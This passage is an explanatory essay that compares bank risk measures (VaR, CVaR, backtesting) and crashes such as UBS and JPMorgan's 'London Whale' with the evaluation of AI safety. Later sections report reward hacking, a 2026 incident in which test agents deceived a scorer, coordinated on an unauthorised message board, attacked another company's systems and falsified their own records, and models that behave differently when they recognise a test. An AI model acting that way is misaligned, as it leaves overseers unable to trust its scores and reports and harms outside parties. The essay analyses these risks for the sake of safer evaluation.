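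UBS based its shareholder report on an account that its general counsel and internal auditors had prepared for the regulator, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission investigated separately, confirmed the bank's conclusions and found no evidence that risk staff had recognised the danger and ignored it. Managers believed the controls worked, and this confidence weakened other safeguards. UBS had no firm limit on the size of its balance sheet until mid-2007, and it lent to its trading businesses on the same favourable terms whatever they bought. Some competitors began cutting back in the third quarter of 2006, but UBS's mortgage and CDO teams were still asking for higher risk limits in 2007, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*.

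In early 2008, UBS removed US mortgages from its daily VaR, calling VaR "neither an adequate measure of the risks" nor a suitable way to control them. *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* reports that the bank's ten-day VaR fell from 665 million to 306 million Swiss francs as a result. Losses exceeded VaR on 11 days that quarter, when they would exceed a correct 99% VaR less than once on average. The new figure perhaps better reflected what VaR could measure, but it covered less of the bank's risk.

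### JPMorgan's "London Whale"

JPMorgan Chase had a better reputation for risk management and came through the 2008 crisis in relatively good shape. Four years later, its chief investment office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The trades were so large that other traders nicknamed the London trader behind them the "Whale".

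In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office exceeded its VaR limit, and at the end of the month it switched to a new VaR model. Its VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, according to the US Senate's investigation. The office's synthetic credit portfolio kept growing, from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)* quotes the Senate's finding that the new model had untested parts and relied on staff to enter trading data by hand every day. The man who ran the model had also developed it, at the portfolio manager's request.

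JPMorgan's internal task force found that the model's spreadsheet miscalculated changes in rates. It should have divided each change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 2% to 4%, the change is 67% of the average but only 33% of the sum. The mistake halved every measured change, which lowered the estimated volatility and VaR.

Explanations of the failure differ. The task force blamed operational errors in the model for masking the losses, according to GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan*. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) also called the office's judgement and execution "poor". The Senate investigators accused the office of manipulating models and hiding hundreds of millions of dollars in losses, according to Investment Executive's *JPMorgan misled investors, regulators*.

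On 10 May 2012, JPMorgan disclosed a loss of about $2 billion since the start of the quarter, according to an order from the SEC, the US securities regulator. By then it had gone back to its old value at risk (VaR) model. Better Markets' *JPMorgan tells SEC new VaR model didn't require prior disclosure* quotes the bank's argument that it had no duty to report an interim change it had already reversed. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* notes concerns that investors had not received adequate information about the risks.

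A correct spreadsheet would not have closed the gap between the VaR and the loss, since even the old model's $132 million was only about 2% of the $6.2 billion lost. VaR measured one day's loss, but the portfolio lost money for months because the bank could not sell it quickly. According to CERF, an economic research centre in California, other traders bet against the Whale once they knew about it, expecting that it would eventually have to sell. Another of JPMorgan's models had estimated a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year at the 99.9% level, but a risk manager dismissed it. That estimate was also a form of VaR, with a smaller α and a much longer period.

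### Which causes CVaR would repair

Many banks calculated VaR by historical simulation. They applied each past day's market movements to the current portfolio and read VaR off the resulting list of losses. The five US banks used between one and five years of data, about three on average. Three years is roughly 750 trading days, so at α = 0.01 VaR is the eighth-largest loss. If a crash follows a calm period, the first seven crash losses cannot raise VaR above the worst loss of the calm period, however large they are.

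CVaR responds to a crash sooner than VaR. Suppose the largest losses in the calm data are all about 10, and the first crash loss is 100. VaR stays at 10, while CVaR rises from 10 to (100 + 6.5 × 10)/7.5 = 22. But both measures were 10 before the crash, so replacing VaR with CVaR would not have given a warning in advance.

Faster updating helps more with this problem. O'Brien and Szerszen tested GARCH, a standard method that forecasts tomorrow's variance from today's forecast and the size of today's unexpected return. During the crisis, losses exceeded the basic GARCH VaR on 2.4–3.4% of days, compared with 2.7–10% for the banks' own VaR. At four of the five banks, the breaches no longer clustered. However, GARCH set its forecasts too high after very large losses.

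Researchers disagree about how much a heavy-tailed version of GARCH helps. *Value-at-Risk at Commercial Banks Before, During and After Financial Crisis*, a study of seven banks by Tran, Gilder and Joseph, found that it performed best during the crisis. O'Brien and Szerszen found only a moderate benefit from heavier tails, and none for the two banks with the most extreme losses.

CVaR helps most with losses far beyond the VaR threshold, provided those losses appear in the data or the assumed shape of the tail allows for them. On the crisis days when bank 2's losses exceeded its VaR, the excess averaged more than three times the bank's average VaR.

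Rising correlations are harder to deal with. Suppose a fund has twenty trades, each with a standard deviation of $10 million. If they are unrelated, the standard deviation of the total is about $45 million, LTCM's target. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, it is $145 million. If results follow a normal distribution, VaR and CVaR calculated with the old correlations will both be too low by a factor of about 3.2. CVaR does better only when the data or the model already include days on which the trades fell together.

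Leaving out a risk also affects both measures. UBS counted its insured CDOs as zero, so any risk measure based on those figures would have ignored them. Illiquidity is often left out because a one-day figure in effect assumes that the bank can sell its positions tomorrow. If selling takes 60 trading days and daily results are independent, the standard deviation over that period is √60, or nearly eight, times the daily one. This still excludes the effect of the bank's own sales on prices.

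Finally, a bank may want to report less risk than it has. *Strategic under reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2016) found that a fall in a bank's capital led to substantially more breaches of its reported VaR in the next quarter. Banks with low capital gain more from reporting less risk, because the rules then require them to hold less capital. Evidence from a point in the rules where this benefit changes abruptly supports the view that the incentive causes the under-reporting. The under-reporting was worst when the whole financial system was under stress.

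Under CVaR, a trader can no longer hide a loss by moving it beyond the VaR threshold. But CVaR does not stop people from choosing convenient data or making errors that favour them. JPMorgan's spreadsheet mistake, for example, would have halved CVaR as well.

### How limits can make a crash worse

The causes above concern how well a firm measures its own risk, but the firm's response to the measurement can also change the risk. In 2002, Daníelsson and Shin distinguished exogenous risk, which comes from outside the financial system, from endogenous risk, which comes from the way people in the system react to events and to one another. Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, use an asteroid hitting the City of London as an example of exogenous risk.

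Risk limits can turn an ordinary fall in prices into a crash through the following loop:

1. Prices fall, and firms that hold the asset lose money.
2. The fall raises measured volatility, and therefore VaR.
3. VaR exceeds the firms' limits, so they have to sell.
4. Their sales push prices down further, and the process starts again.

Suppose ten banks each hold $1 billion of the same bond. Measured volatility is 1% a day, so with a normal distribution each bank's VaR at α = 0.01 is $23.3 million, and its VaR limit is the same amount. After each day, the banks set the new variance to 94% of the old variance plus 6% of that day's squared price change, as RiskMetrics did. Every $1 billion of sales lowers the price by 2% the next day. Bad news then lowers the price by 3%.

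| Day | Fall in price | Measured volatility | Each bank's VaR before it sells | Each bank's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 1.22% | $27.5 million | $148 million |
| 2 | 3.0% | 1.38% | $25.7 million | $75 million |
| 3 | 1.5% | 1.39% | $23.1 million | none |

The news lowered the price by 3%, but the total fall was 7.3%. The banks' sales caused most of the fall, even though each bank acted sensibly by reducing its own risk. If only one of the ten banks had such a limit, it would sell the same $148 million on the first day, the price would fall by another 0.3% and the selling would stop.

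A limit set at the initial CVaR of $26.7 million would force the banks to sell the same amounts as a VaR limit would. For a normal distribution at α = 0.01, CVaR is 2.67 times the standard deviation and VaR is 2.33 times, so both rise by the same percentage when volatility rises.

The loop also runs in the other direction. O'Brien and Berkowitz, in *Estimating Bank Trading Risk*, summarise the argument that when volatility is low, VaR falls and firms can buy more, which pushes prices up. A long calm period can therefore leave firms with larger positions and reassuring VaR figures just before a crash.

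Daníelsson and colleagues argue that the initial losses in 2008 were too small to explain the crisis. Subprime mortgages, which are loans to riskier borrowers, totaled less than $1 trillion. Even if half the borrowers had defaulted and lenders had recovered only half the money, the loss would have been under $250 billion. US investors lost about $600 billion in the stock market crash of October 1987, with practically no effect on the wider economy. The comparison suggests the reaction to the losses mattered more than their size, although the mortgage losses also fell on banks that had borrowed heavily.

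It is less clear how much of the reaction came from VaR limits. The five US banks' VaRs rose together during the crisis, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.82. But they rose over months, and O'Brien and Szerszen doubt that such slow changes could cause the rapid feedback that the theory predicts. In Daníelsson and colleagues' version of the loop, minimum capital rules and lenders' demands for more collateral when prices fall can also force firms to sell.

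### Wrong tool or inherent limit?

Shadwick argues that the crisis discredited the tools banks used, not statistics in general. In his view, expected shortfall combined with extreme value theory would have given warning of both the likelihood and the severity of the losses. His main evidence is a series of monthly forecasts for Citigroup shares. Each used the previous 250 trading days to estimate the average loss on days worse than any of them.

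| Forecast made at the end of | Worst loss in the previous 250 days | Forecast average of any worse losses | Actual average of worse losses in the next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| July 2007 | 3.9% | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| August 2008 | 9.7% | 15.5% | 12.7% |
| October 2008 | 18.5% | 29.1% | 23.3% |
| January 2009 | 26.3% | 43.3% | 39.0% |

Except for the first, every forecast for a month when Citigroup set a new record loss was higher than the average of those losses. This is good evidence that the method can estimate how much worse the next record will be. But the forecast rose from 3.7% to 43.3% only as the losses grew, and nobody could have learned from the January 2007 figure that a 39% loss was two years away.

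The method was worse at predicting how often record losses would occur. At the end of October 2008, it put the chance of a loss worse than 18.5% at 1 in 187 on any given day. Three such losses occurred on consecutive days in November. Losses cluster in a crisis, but the estimate was based on a constant daily risk.

Shadwick also tested a trading rule that moved money between Citigroup shares and cash to keep the estimated expected shortfall at 4% a day. Over 1,400 trading days, an investor who held only the shares would have lost more than 4% on 97 days, and 39% on the worst day. With the rule, there were 4 such days and the worst loss was 5.1%. The test used software from Shadwick's own company, but the difference is very large. The test also assumes that the investor can sell without affecting the price. That is reasonable for one small shareholder, but if all of Citigroup's shareholders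 had followed the rule, they would have tried to sell at the same time and found few buyers.

Daníelsson and colleagues object that nearly all risk models treat risk as exogenous. They consider this mostly harmless when a firm is small and others act independently. In a crisis, firms act together, so data from calmer times no longer describe the market, and a better formula for the tail does not change this. They also point out that widely used models gave very different probabilities of a large market move when the Swiss franc jumped in January 2015, and that it is difficult or impossible to establish which model is right.

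O'Brien and Szerszen's study tests Shadwick's claim more directly because it applies expected shortfall and extreme value theory to banks' actual trading results. The table compares the average forecast with the average loss on days when losses exceeded VaR, in the study's standardised units.

| Bank | Forecast, before June 2007 | Actual loss | Forecast, from June 2007 | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
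| 1 | 1.18 | 1.19 | 3.16 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 4.30 | 5.82 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 3.36 | 4.20 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 2.11 | 3.85 |
| 5 | – | – | 1.40 | 1.68 |

Actual losses were 1% to 19% higher than forecast before the crisis and 20% to 83% higher during it. Averaged over all days in the crisis, the forecasts were too high because they jumped after each large loss, but they were too low on the days when large losses occurred. The method still indicated the possible losses much better than some of the banks' VaRs did. The results therefore support Shadwick's claim that banks could have used better tools, but not his claim that those tools would have solved the problem.

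All these tests apply a new measure to past positions and prices, so they cannot show what would have happened if banks had used CVaR limits at the time. Some banks might have bought fewer mortgage investments, which would have made the crash smaller. Others might have found investments that looked safe under CVaR, since traders can exploit any fixed limit to some extent. UBS's figures were based on five years of calm prices, which would have made its super senior CDOs look safe under either measure.

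## Whether the lesson of the crashes applies to AI

Several writers compare AI systems with the people and firms that financial regulators supervise. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) treats AI as a "rational maximising agent", because economists already know how such agents can destabilise markets. *Why AI agents are like staff you can't trust* (Mannix, 2026) urges risk managers to take "a more adversarial approach". Nagaraj and Lee say banks' methods for checking their own models are "not a metaphor but the appropriate regulatory frame" for AI agents.

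Others doubt that banks' methods transfer so easily to AI. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) objects that these methods assume a model stays the same between reviews, but many AI systems continue to learn after approval. The crashes also had several causes, some of which have closer parallels in AI than others.

### A trader under a VaR limit

A risk limit can change how much risk people take, sometimes for the worse. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) studies a risk-averse investor who must keep VaR below a limit. It assumes that the investor can buy contracts that pay out in any chosen circumstances. Contracts that pay out in a crash are expensive relative to how likely they are to pay out, because people need money most in a crash.

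Suppose an investor has $100, there is no interest, and each 1% increase in wealth is worth the same to the investor. The last three columns of the table show the investor's final wealth without a limit, with a VaR limit of $10 at α = 0.05, and with an alternative limit that Basak and Shapiro proposed.

| State of the market | Probability | Price of a contract paying $1 | No limit | VaR limit | Expected-loss limit |
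|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | $0.70 | $114.30 | $110.30 | $108.60 |
| Poor | 15% | $0.20 | $75.00 | $90.00 | $90.00 |
| Terrible | 5% | $0.10 | $50.00 | $48.20 | $60.00 |

The VaR limit requires the investor to have at least $90 with a probability of 95%. Raising wealth in the poor state from $75 to $90 costs $3. The investor pays for part of this by accepting less wealth in the terrible state, where the limit does not apply. VaR falls from $25 to $10, but the loss in the terrible state rises from $50 to $51.80. The limit still reduces the expected loss over the two bad states from $6.25 to $4.09.

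Basak and Shapiro proved that an investor bound by such a limit always leaves the worst states, with a total probability of exactly α, uninsured. Their alternative limits the cost of insuring against every shortfall below the $90 floor. With a limit of $3, shown in the last column, the loss in the terrible state falls to $40. Like CVaR, this limit accounts for both the size and the probability of losses.

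Later work suggests that VaR limits are less harmful in some markets. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* finds that sudden price jumps push an investor with a VaR limit towards insuring all states, which reduces the harm. Basak and Shapiro also concluded that investors with VaR limits make falling markets more volatile, but Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, found that such investors tend to reduce volatility, with some exceptions.

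### A trader who does not bear the worst losses

A CVaR limit would respond to the larger loss in the terrible state. But *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) shows that such a limit can fail completely when a trader cares little about extreme losses. Traders often share in profits through a bonus, while the most they can lose is their job and reputation. The theorem applies when the trader's dislike of a loss of x grows no faster than x^η, for some η below 1. If it grows as x^0.5, for example, a loss a hundred times as large is only ten times as bad for the trader.

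Suppose the trader gains g with probability 1 − p and loses K with probability p, where p is smaller than α. The worst fraction α of outcomes then contains all of the disasters and some of the gains, so

CVaR = (pK − (α − p)g)/α

If the limit on CVaR is R, the trader can choose

K = (αR + (α − p)g)/p

As p shrinks, K grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, and the trader's average dislike of the disaster, p × K^η, shrinks towards zero. The table shows three positions with α = 0.05 and g = R = $10 million. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

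| Chance of disaster | Loss in a disaster | CVaR | Average result | Average result if losses count only up to 50 | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 9 | 9.40 | 81 |
| 0.1% | 990 | 10 | 9 | 9.94 | 980 |
| 0.01% | 9,990 | 10 | 9 | 9.99 | 9,980 |

All three positions have the same CVaR and the same average result. A trader who bears only the first $50 million of losses prefers the third, in which the disaster costs the bank almost $10 billion.

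The trader pays for the steady gain by selling insurance against the disaster. In the Black–Scholes model, a standard theory of option prices, the price of this insurance per dollar of expected payout grows without bound as the disaster becomes more extreme. The trader can therefore finance a gain of any size while staying within the CVaR limit. Armstrong and Brigo conclude that the limit does not reduce the best result the trader can achieve.

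Armstrong and Brigo propose penalising losses more than in proportion to their size, as the average squared loss does in the last column. A limit of 100 on that figure would allow the first position and rule out the other two. They prove that limits of this kind can restrain the trader under fairly mild conditions on market prices.

The theorem also assumes that the bank applies the limit only to the final result, whereas most banks recalculate risk at least daily. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) examines a limit that applies throughout. At each check, the bank estimates the CVaR of its current position over a short period ahead, and the limit caps the size of the position unless the investment's Sharpe ratio is very high. If interest is zero and α = 0.05, the paper's formula gives a threshold of 2.06/√Δ for the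 annual Sharpe ratio, where Δ is the length of the period in years. For one trading day the threshold is about 33, far above the Sharpe ratio of any ordinary investment.

Frequent checks can therefore restrain a trader who buys and sells only shares. But Armstrong and colleagues argue that the checks fail again if the trader can use derivatives. The trader can keep renewing a bet against a rare disaster, and each bet meets the limit when the bank checks it.

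### When a trained system resembles that trader

An AI system has no bonus and no job to lose, so any resemblance has to come from its training. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average return and counts losses in full. All three positions in the table average $9 million, so a system trained this way would have no reason to prefer or avoid the rare disaster.

A ceiling on the penalty changes this. Many automatic scores for harm run from 0 to 1, and a simulation may give the same penalty for every kind of crash. A system trained on such scores in effect has limited liability and, like the trader, does best with the last position. A separate CVaR limit on the true loss would not rule out that position, because all three positions meet the limit. If the limit also used the capped score, a loss of $90 million and one of $9,990 million would count the same.

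Training can have a similar effect even when there is no ceiling. A batch of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of containing none of the disasters in the last row. Most updates are therefore based only on the steady gain of $10 million, and training reinforces whatever produced it.

The theorem does not apply to every AI system. It assumes that the trader knows the probabilities and can construct almost any pattern of gains and losses. An agent that trades or manages a computer network has some of this freedom, but a program that sorts photographs has almost none. The theorem also assumes that the trader is maximising something else, subject to a limit on CVaR. If CVaR is the training objective, as in many of the methods described earlier, the system has no incentive to choose the last position over the first.

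Basak and Shapiro's result has a looser parallel in tests that limit how often a system fails. Suppose a developer must show that 95% of answers are acceptable. The developer can meet this requirement with the least effort by fixing the easiest failures and leaving the hardest 5% alone, and may even accept worse answers there if that helps elsewhere. This is only an analogy, because training has no market prices and an improvement in one area can also help in others.

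### Gaming the score

In 1974 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. Danielsson and Uthemann apply this to financial regulation, where firms change their behaviour in response to the rules. The equivalent in AI is reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. Aldridge and Krawciw cite a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that most substitutes for a true objective can in principle be exploited this way, without restrictive assumptions.

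A reward model is such a substitute, and CVaR does not protect against its errors. Suppose 5% of a language model's answers cause a harm of 100 and the rest cause none. The reward model scores four fifths of the harmful answers correctly and the other fifth as harmless. The table shows two possible results of training at α = 0.05.

| | Harmful answers recognised | Harmful answers missed | CVaR of the scores | CVaR of the actual harm |
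|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4% | 1% | 80 | 100 |
| The model stops giving the recognised kind | 0% | 1% | 0 | 20 |
| The model replaces them with the missed kind | 0% | 5% | 0 | 100 |

Training appears to work perfectly in both cases, but in the second it does not reduce harm. A developer needs other evidence, such as people's ratings of a sample of answers, to tell the two cases apart.

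An incident in July 2026 showed how far AI agents may go to influence a score. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI was testing agents on computer-security tasks, some of which were impossible because of unintended faults. Many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. They communicated through an unauthorised message board and went on to attack another company's systems. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked.

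The agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained some falsified material, though all the changes it saw were small. A risk figure based on false records will be wrong whatever measure is used, as JPMorgan's spreadsheet error showed.

The incident is indirect evidence about CVaR training, because these agents were trying to pass a test rather than lower a CVaR, and the scorer was not a reward model. METR also had to rely heavily on AI tools to read the records, and it describes these tools as often unreliable. But the lesson from finance applies with little change: if a system can improve its score without doing what its developers want, a better score does not show that it has become safer.

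### Tests that do not represent use

Banks' VaRs were too low in 2007 partly because they were based on data from calm years. Danielsson and Uthemann cite data showing that a typical developed country has a systemic financial crisis in only one year out of 43. They add that each crisis differs in its details, so analysts often learn only afterwards which data mattered.

They distinguish this problem from everyday supervision, where data are plentiful, rules change slowly and mistakes do little harm. AI failures divide in a similar way, since developers have plenty of data on false answers but none on disasters that have never happened.

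An AI system can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness and usually look for signs of it in the text a model writes while working through a problem. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

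If a system fails with probability p when it does not recognise a test, and never fails when it does, the test will show a failure rate of

p × (1 − s)

where s is the share of tests it recognises. With p = 10% and s = 20.6%, the measured rate is about 8%, which is a modest error. If s reached 99%, the measured rate would be 0.1%, a hundred times too low.

This formula assumes that the system recognises dangerous and harmless tests equally often. Suppose instead that it recognises only the most dangerous fifth of the tests, and that these are the only ones it would otherwise fail. The measured failure rate would then be zero, even though average evaluation awareness was only 20%. CVaR is especially vulnerable to this problem because it depends only on the worst results. Written signs of awareness may also miss cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

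More recent evidence that AI systems can reason about a test comes from METR's report, in which agents used the published paper about their benchmark to infer how the scorer would judge them. They were partly wrong, because they expected a check that OpenAI had apparently not included. Knowing about the test also did not make them behave better. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a system look either worse or better in tests than it does in normal use.

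The lesson about unrepresentative data also applies to AI, but an AI system may respond to the test itself. Past market prices do not change because a bank uses them to calculate VaR. The closer parallel in finance is a bank that reports less risk when its regulator is watching its capital.

Even a representative test can become out of date. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hypothetical hedge fund whose trading model retrains every month and depends on another company's language model. After eighteen months, both models may behave differently from when the fund approved them. The supplier could change its model and alter the fund's risk without setting off an alarm, because no single part of the system would be broken.

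### Failures that happen together

LTCM's trades looked unrelated until they all lost money at once. AI agents can also fail together, especially if they use the same model or communicate. In the July 2026 incident, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. That was 58% of the agents on the board, but only a few per cent of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched in the experiment.

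Tests of one agent at a time could easily have missed this behaviour. METR found that the agents together reached goals none could have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others. Scoring each agent separately would count this as one agent's failure, although it made the group more capable.

Correlation also makes a large test less informative. If n results each have standard deviation σ, and every pair has correlation r, the standard deviation of their average is

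σ√(r + (1 − r)/n)

The average result of 1,200 independent agents has a standard deviation of 0.029σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single agent's result. If the correlation between agents is only 0.1, the standard deviation of the average is 0.317σ, eleven times as large, and the average is about as precise as that of ten independent agents. Adding more agents hardly helps, because at this correlation the standard deviation cannot fall below 0.316σ. One incident is not enough to estimate the correlation between real agents, which probably varies with the task and with whether they can communicate.

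Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for CVaR. If many agents share a model, a flaw in it creates a minimum tail risk that adding agents cannot remove. This resembles the shared risk in the asset-pricing model for trading strategies described earlier. Using several different models would reduce the risk from a shared flaw.

In Nagaraj and Lee's theory, agents with no model in common can still start to fail together if they rely more on one another under stress. Separating their computer systems may not be enough either, because one agent can use an ordinary message to persuade another to do something harmful. The paper shows how such failures could arise but not how likely they are.

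Agents may also coordinate without exchanging messages. Aldridge and Krawciw describe simulations by Dou and colleagues in which trading programs learned to keep their profits above the competitive level. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and there was no agreement between them for a regulator to find.

The feedback between falling prices and forced sales applies less well to AI. When a chatbot refuses one user's request, its answer to the next user does not become more dangerous. AI systems that trade could still create this kind of feedback, and Danielsson and Uthemann expect them to face much the same problems with panics as people do. Outside finance, the risk of such feedback depends mainly on how much AI systems respond to one another.

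### Where AI differs from a bank

In some respects, AI developers have an easier task than banks. A bank has only one history and collects about 250 daily results a year. A developer can run a system 100,000 times on chosen tasks and get as many results as a bank would collect in 400 years. UBS could not rerun 2007 with a smaller holding of mortgage investments, but a developer can recreate rare conditions, repeat a failure to find its cause and test a correction before releasing it.

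Running a test more times reduces random error, but it does not correct a faulty score or add conditions the developer left out. If a system recognises the test, 100,000 runs will give a precise estimate of how it behaves when tested, which may differ from how it behaves in use.

A developer can also switch off a system that it controls, usually without the losses a bank suffers when it sells in a falling market. But somebody has to notice the problem first. The agents on the message board were active for days, and became less active after many of their runs had ended. Switching off a model also cannot undo what it has already done or remove copies that other people have downloaded.

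Banks have another advantage over AI developers: market prices change within seconds, so a bank can compare each day's loss with its VaR. A developer may never hear about a harmful answer in a private conversation, and a system can give bad medical advice for years before anyone notices. But rapid price changes can also spread a crash from one bank to another, a danger that most AI systems outside finance do not face.

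AI harms, unlike financial losses, have no common unit, so someone has to decide how to weigh them against each other before calculating a single CVaR. Suppose that in the worst 5% of its runs, system A leaks ten private records on average and causes no other harm, while system B leaks nothing and loses $500 on average. System A has the lower CVaR only if a leaked record counts as less than $50, and neither tests nor mathematics can determine how much a record should count.

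Finally, some AI harms are permanent, unlike most financial losses. An annual CVaR can stay the same every year while the cumulative chance of a permanent disaster grows. If the probability is 0.1% every year, the chance of at least one disaster in 50 years is 4.9%. This adds to Nagaraj and Lee's case for preventing irreversible actions instead of relying on detection.

### Lower CVaR and a safe system

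Experiments such as the driving simulation described earlier are evidence that CVaR training can reduce tail risk under the conditions tested. The crashes are no reason to reject these results, since better measures of the tail would have helped banks too.

A developer needs much more evidence than a lower CVaR to claim that a system is safe. The score has to reflect the harm that matters, the tests have to cover the conditions of use, and the system has to behave the same way outside the tests. The developer also has to consider what happens when many copies run together. Even then, the remaining tail risk may be too high, because a lower CVaR only means that the measured risk is lower than before or lower than another system's.

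The CVaR in tests can differ greatly from the CVaR in use, even when only a small part of a system's use falls outside the tests. Suppose that every run in the worst 5% of tests has a loss of 20, and that training reduces this to 10, which halves the CVaR in the tests. If 1% of actual use involves untested conditions, with a loss of 1,000 each time, the CVaR in use falls only from (1 × 1,000 + 4 × 20)/5 = 216 to (1 × 1,000 + 4 × 10)/5 = 208, a reduction of less than 4%.

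## Safeguards used alongside a risk measure

Bank supervisors have never relied on VaR alone. In the 1990s, when they first let banks use their own VaR models to set capital, they also required regular checks of the forecasts against actual results. After the losses of 2007–08, they added safeguards for when the risk figure is badly wrong. Several of these safeguards have counterparts in AI, but few are compulsory there.

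### Backtesting and incident counts

The standard check on VaR comes from the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The committee writes international standards for banks, which national authorities put into law. If a bank's one-day VaR at α = 0.01 is correct, losses should exceed it on about 2.5 of the 250 trading days in a year. The supervisor counts the days when losses exceed VaR, which are called exceptions. Under the 1996 rules, a bank's capital requirement was its VaR multiplied by at least three, and the multiplier rose with the number of exceptions.

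| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance if VaR is correct | Chance if losses exceed VaR on 3% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 3.40–3.85 | 10.8% | 65.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

The increases in the multiplier roughly correct for a VaR that is too low. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that losses exceed VaR on 2% of days. With a normal distribution, VaR would have to be about 14% higher to bring this down to 1%, which is equivalent to raising the multiplier from 3 to 3.4. A bank in the yellow zone can avoid the increase by showing that its model is sound, but in the red zone the increase is almost automatic.

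The committee admits that the test cannot reliably separate good models from bad ones. A model whose VaR is exceeded three times as often as it should be still has a 12.8% chance of being placed in the green zone. The calculation also assumes that exceptions are independent, although they cluster in a crisis. The zones treat a loss far above VaR the same as one just above it, although the committee asks supervisors to take the size of the loss into account. The test also reacts late: one of the five US banks described earlier had losses above VaR on 10% of days during the crisis, or about 25 exceptions a year, but it would have reached the red zone only after the first ten.

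The current rules, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, base capital on expected shortfall, which is harder to score, but still use VaR for the backtest. They also test each trading desk. A desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, can no longer use the bank's own model to calculate its capital. A day also counts as an exception if the bank cannot produce a VaR or a trading result for it.

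An AI developer could run a similar check by forecasting how often a system will cause serious incidents and comparing the forecast with what happens in use. If the forecast is one incident per 100,000 conversations, the developer should expect ten in a million conversations. Under the Basel Committee's method, the yellow zone would then run from 15 to 23 incidents, and the red zone would start at 24.

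Incidents are hard to find. A bank normally knows its trading result by the end of the day, but a developer has to notice the harmful conversations. If it notices only a third of them, it will count 30 incidents as ten and the system will stay in the green zone. The Basel rule on missing data could be useful here, because a developer would keep better records if each missing record counted as an incident.

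Only parts of such a check exist in 2026. OpenAI's simulations of realistic use produce something like a forecast, but no regulator is known to require developers to publish forecast incident rates or to penalise them when the actual rates are higher. The closest counterpart to the red zone is a pause after an incident. Some developers paused training or testing in 2026 after incidents with their AI agents, but they decided for themselves when to stop and resume. The Basel Committee, by contrast, set its limit of ten exceptions in advance.

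### Stressed VaR and expected shortfall

A backtest finds a bad model only after the losses have happened. Supervisors introduced stressed VaR to keep capital from falling too low in calm years. Most banks' trading losses in the crisis were significantly higher than the minimum capital for market risk, according to the Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework*. The committee therefore told banks to base capital on two VaR figures for their current portfolio, one calculated with price movements from the most recent year and the other with those from a year of heavy losses. The committee's *Adjustments to the Basel II market risk framework* (2010) defines the year of heavy losses as a continuous 12-month period of significant financial stress.

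Suppose a portfolio's daily results have a standard deviation of $10 million in recent data and $40 million in data from the stress year. If the results are normally distributed and α = 0.01, VaR is $23 million and stressed VaR is $93 million, a total of $116 million. If a new crisis raises recent volatility to the level of the stress year, ordinary VaR quadruples, but the total rises by only 60%, to $186 million. The bank has more capital before the crisis and its capital requirement rises by a smaller percentage during it, so it has less need to sell into a falling market.

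Stressed VaR still depends on history, so it can't show how much an investment could lose if that investment has never had a bad year, as was nearly true of UBS's safest mortgage investments before 2007. The closest AI equivalent to stressed VaR is to test each new system on the worst conditions that earlier systems faced, such as a collection of prompts that once produced harmful answers. Developers can do this with public test sets like HarmBench, but an old test set won't include newer attacks.

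The Basel Committee later replaced both versions of VaR with expected shortfall at 97.5% confidence (α = 0.025), calculated for a period of stress. FindKnowDo's *Basel Committee Tightens Capital Requirements for Market Risk* quotes the committee's aim of "a more prudent capture of 'tail risk'". The change makes almost no difference for a normal distribution, where expected shortfall at 97.5% is 2.34 standard deviations and VaR at 99% is 2.33. With a heavy tail such as P(L > x) = x^(−2.5), expected shortfall at 97.5% is 16% higher than VaR at 99%. For a bond with a 0.9% chance of losing $100, the measure rises from zero to $36. The new rules also drop the assumption that a bank can sell everything within ten days and use longer periods for assets that are harder to sell, which would have been relevant to JPMorgan's portfolio in 2012.

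Many banks have yet to apply these rules:

- Japan adopted them in March 2024, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight.
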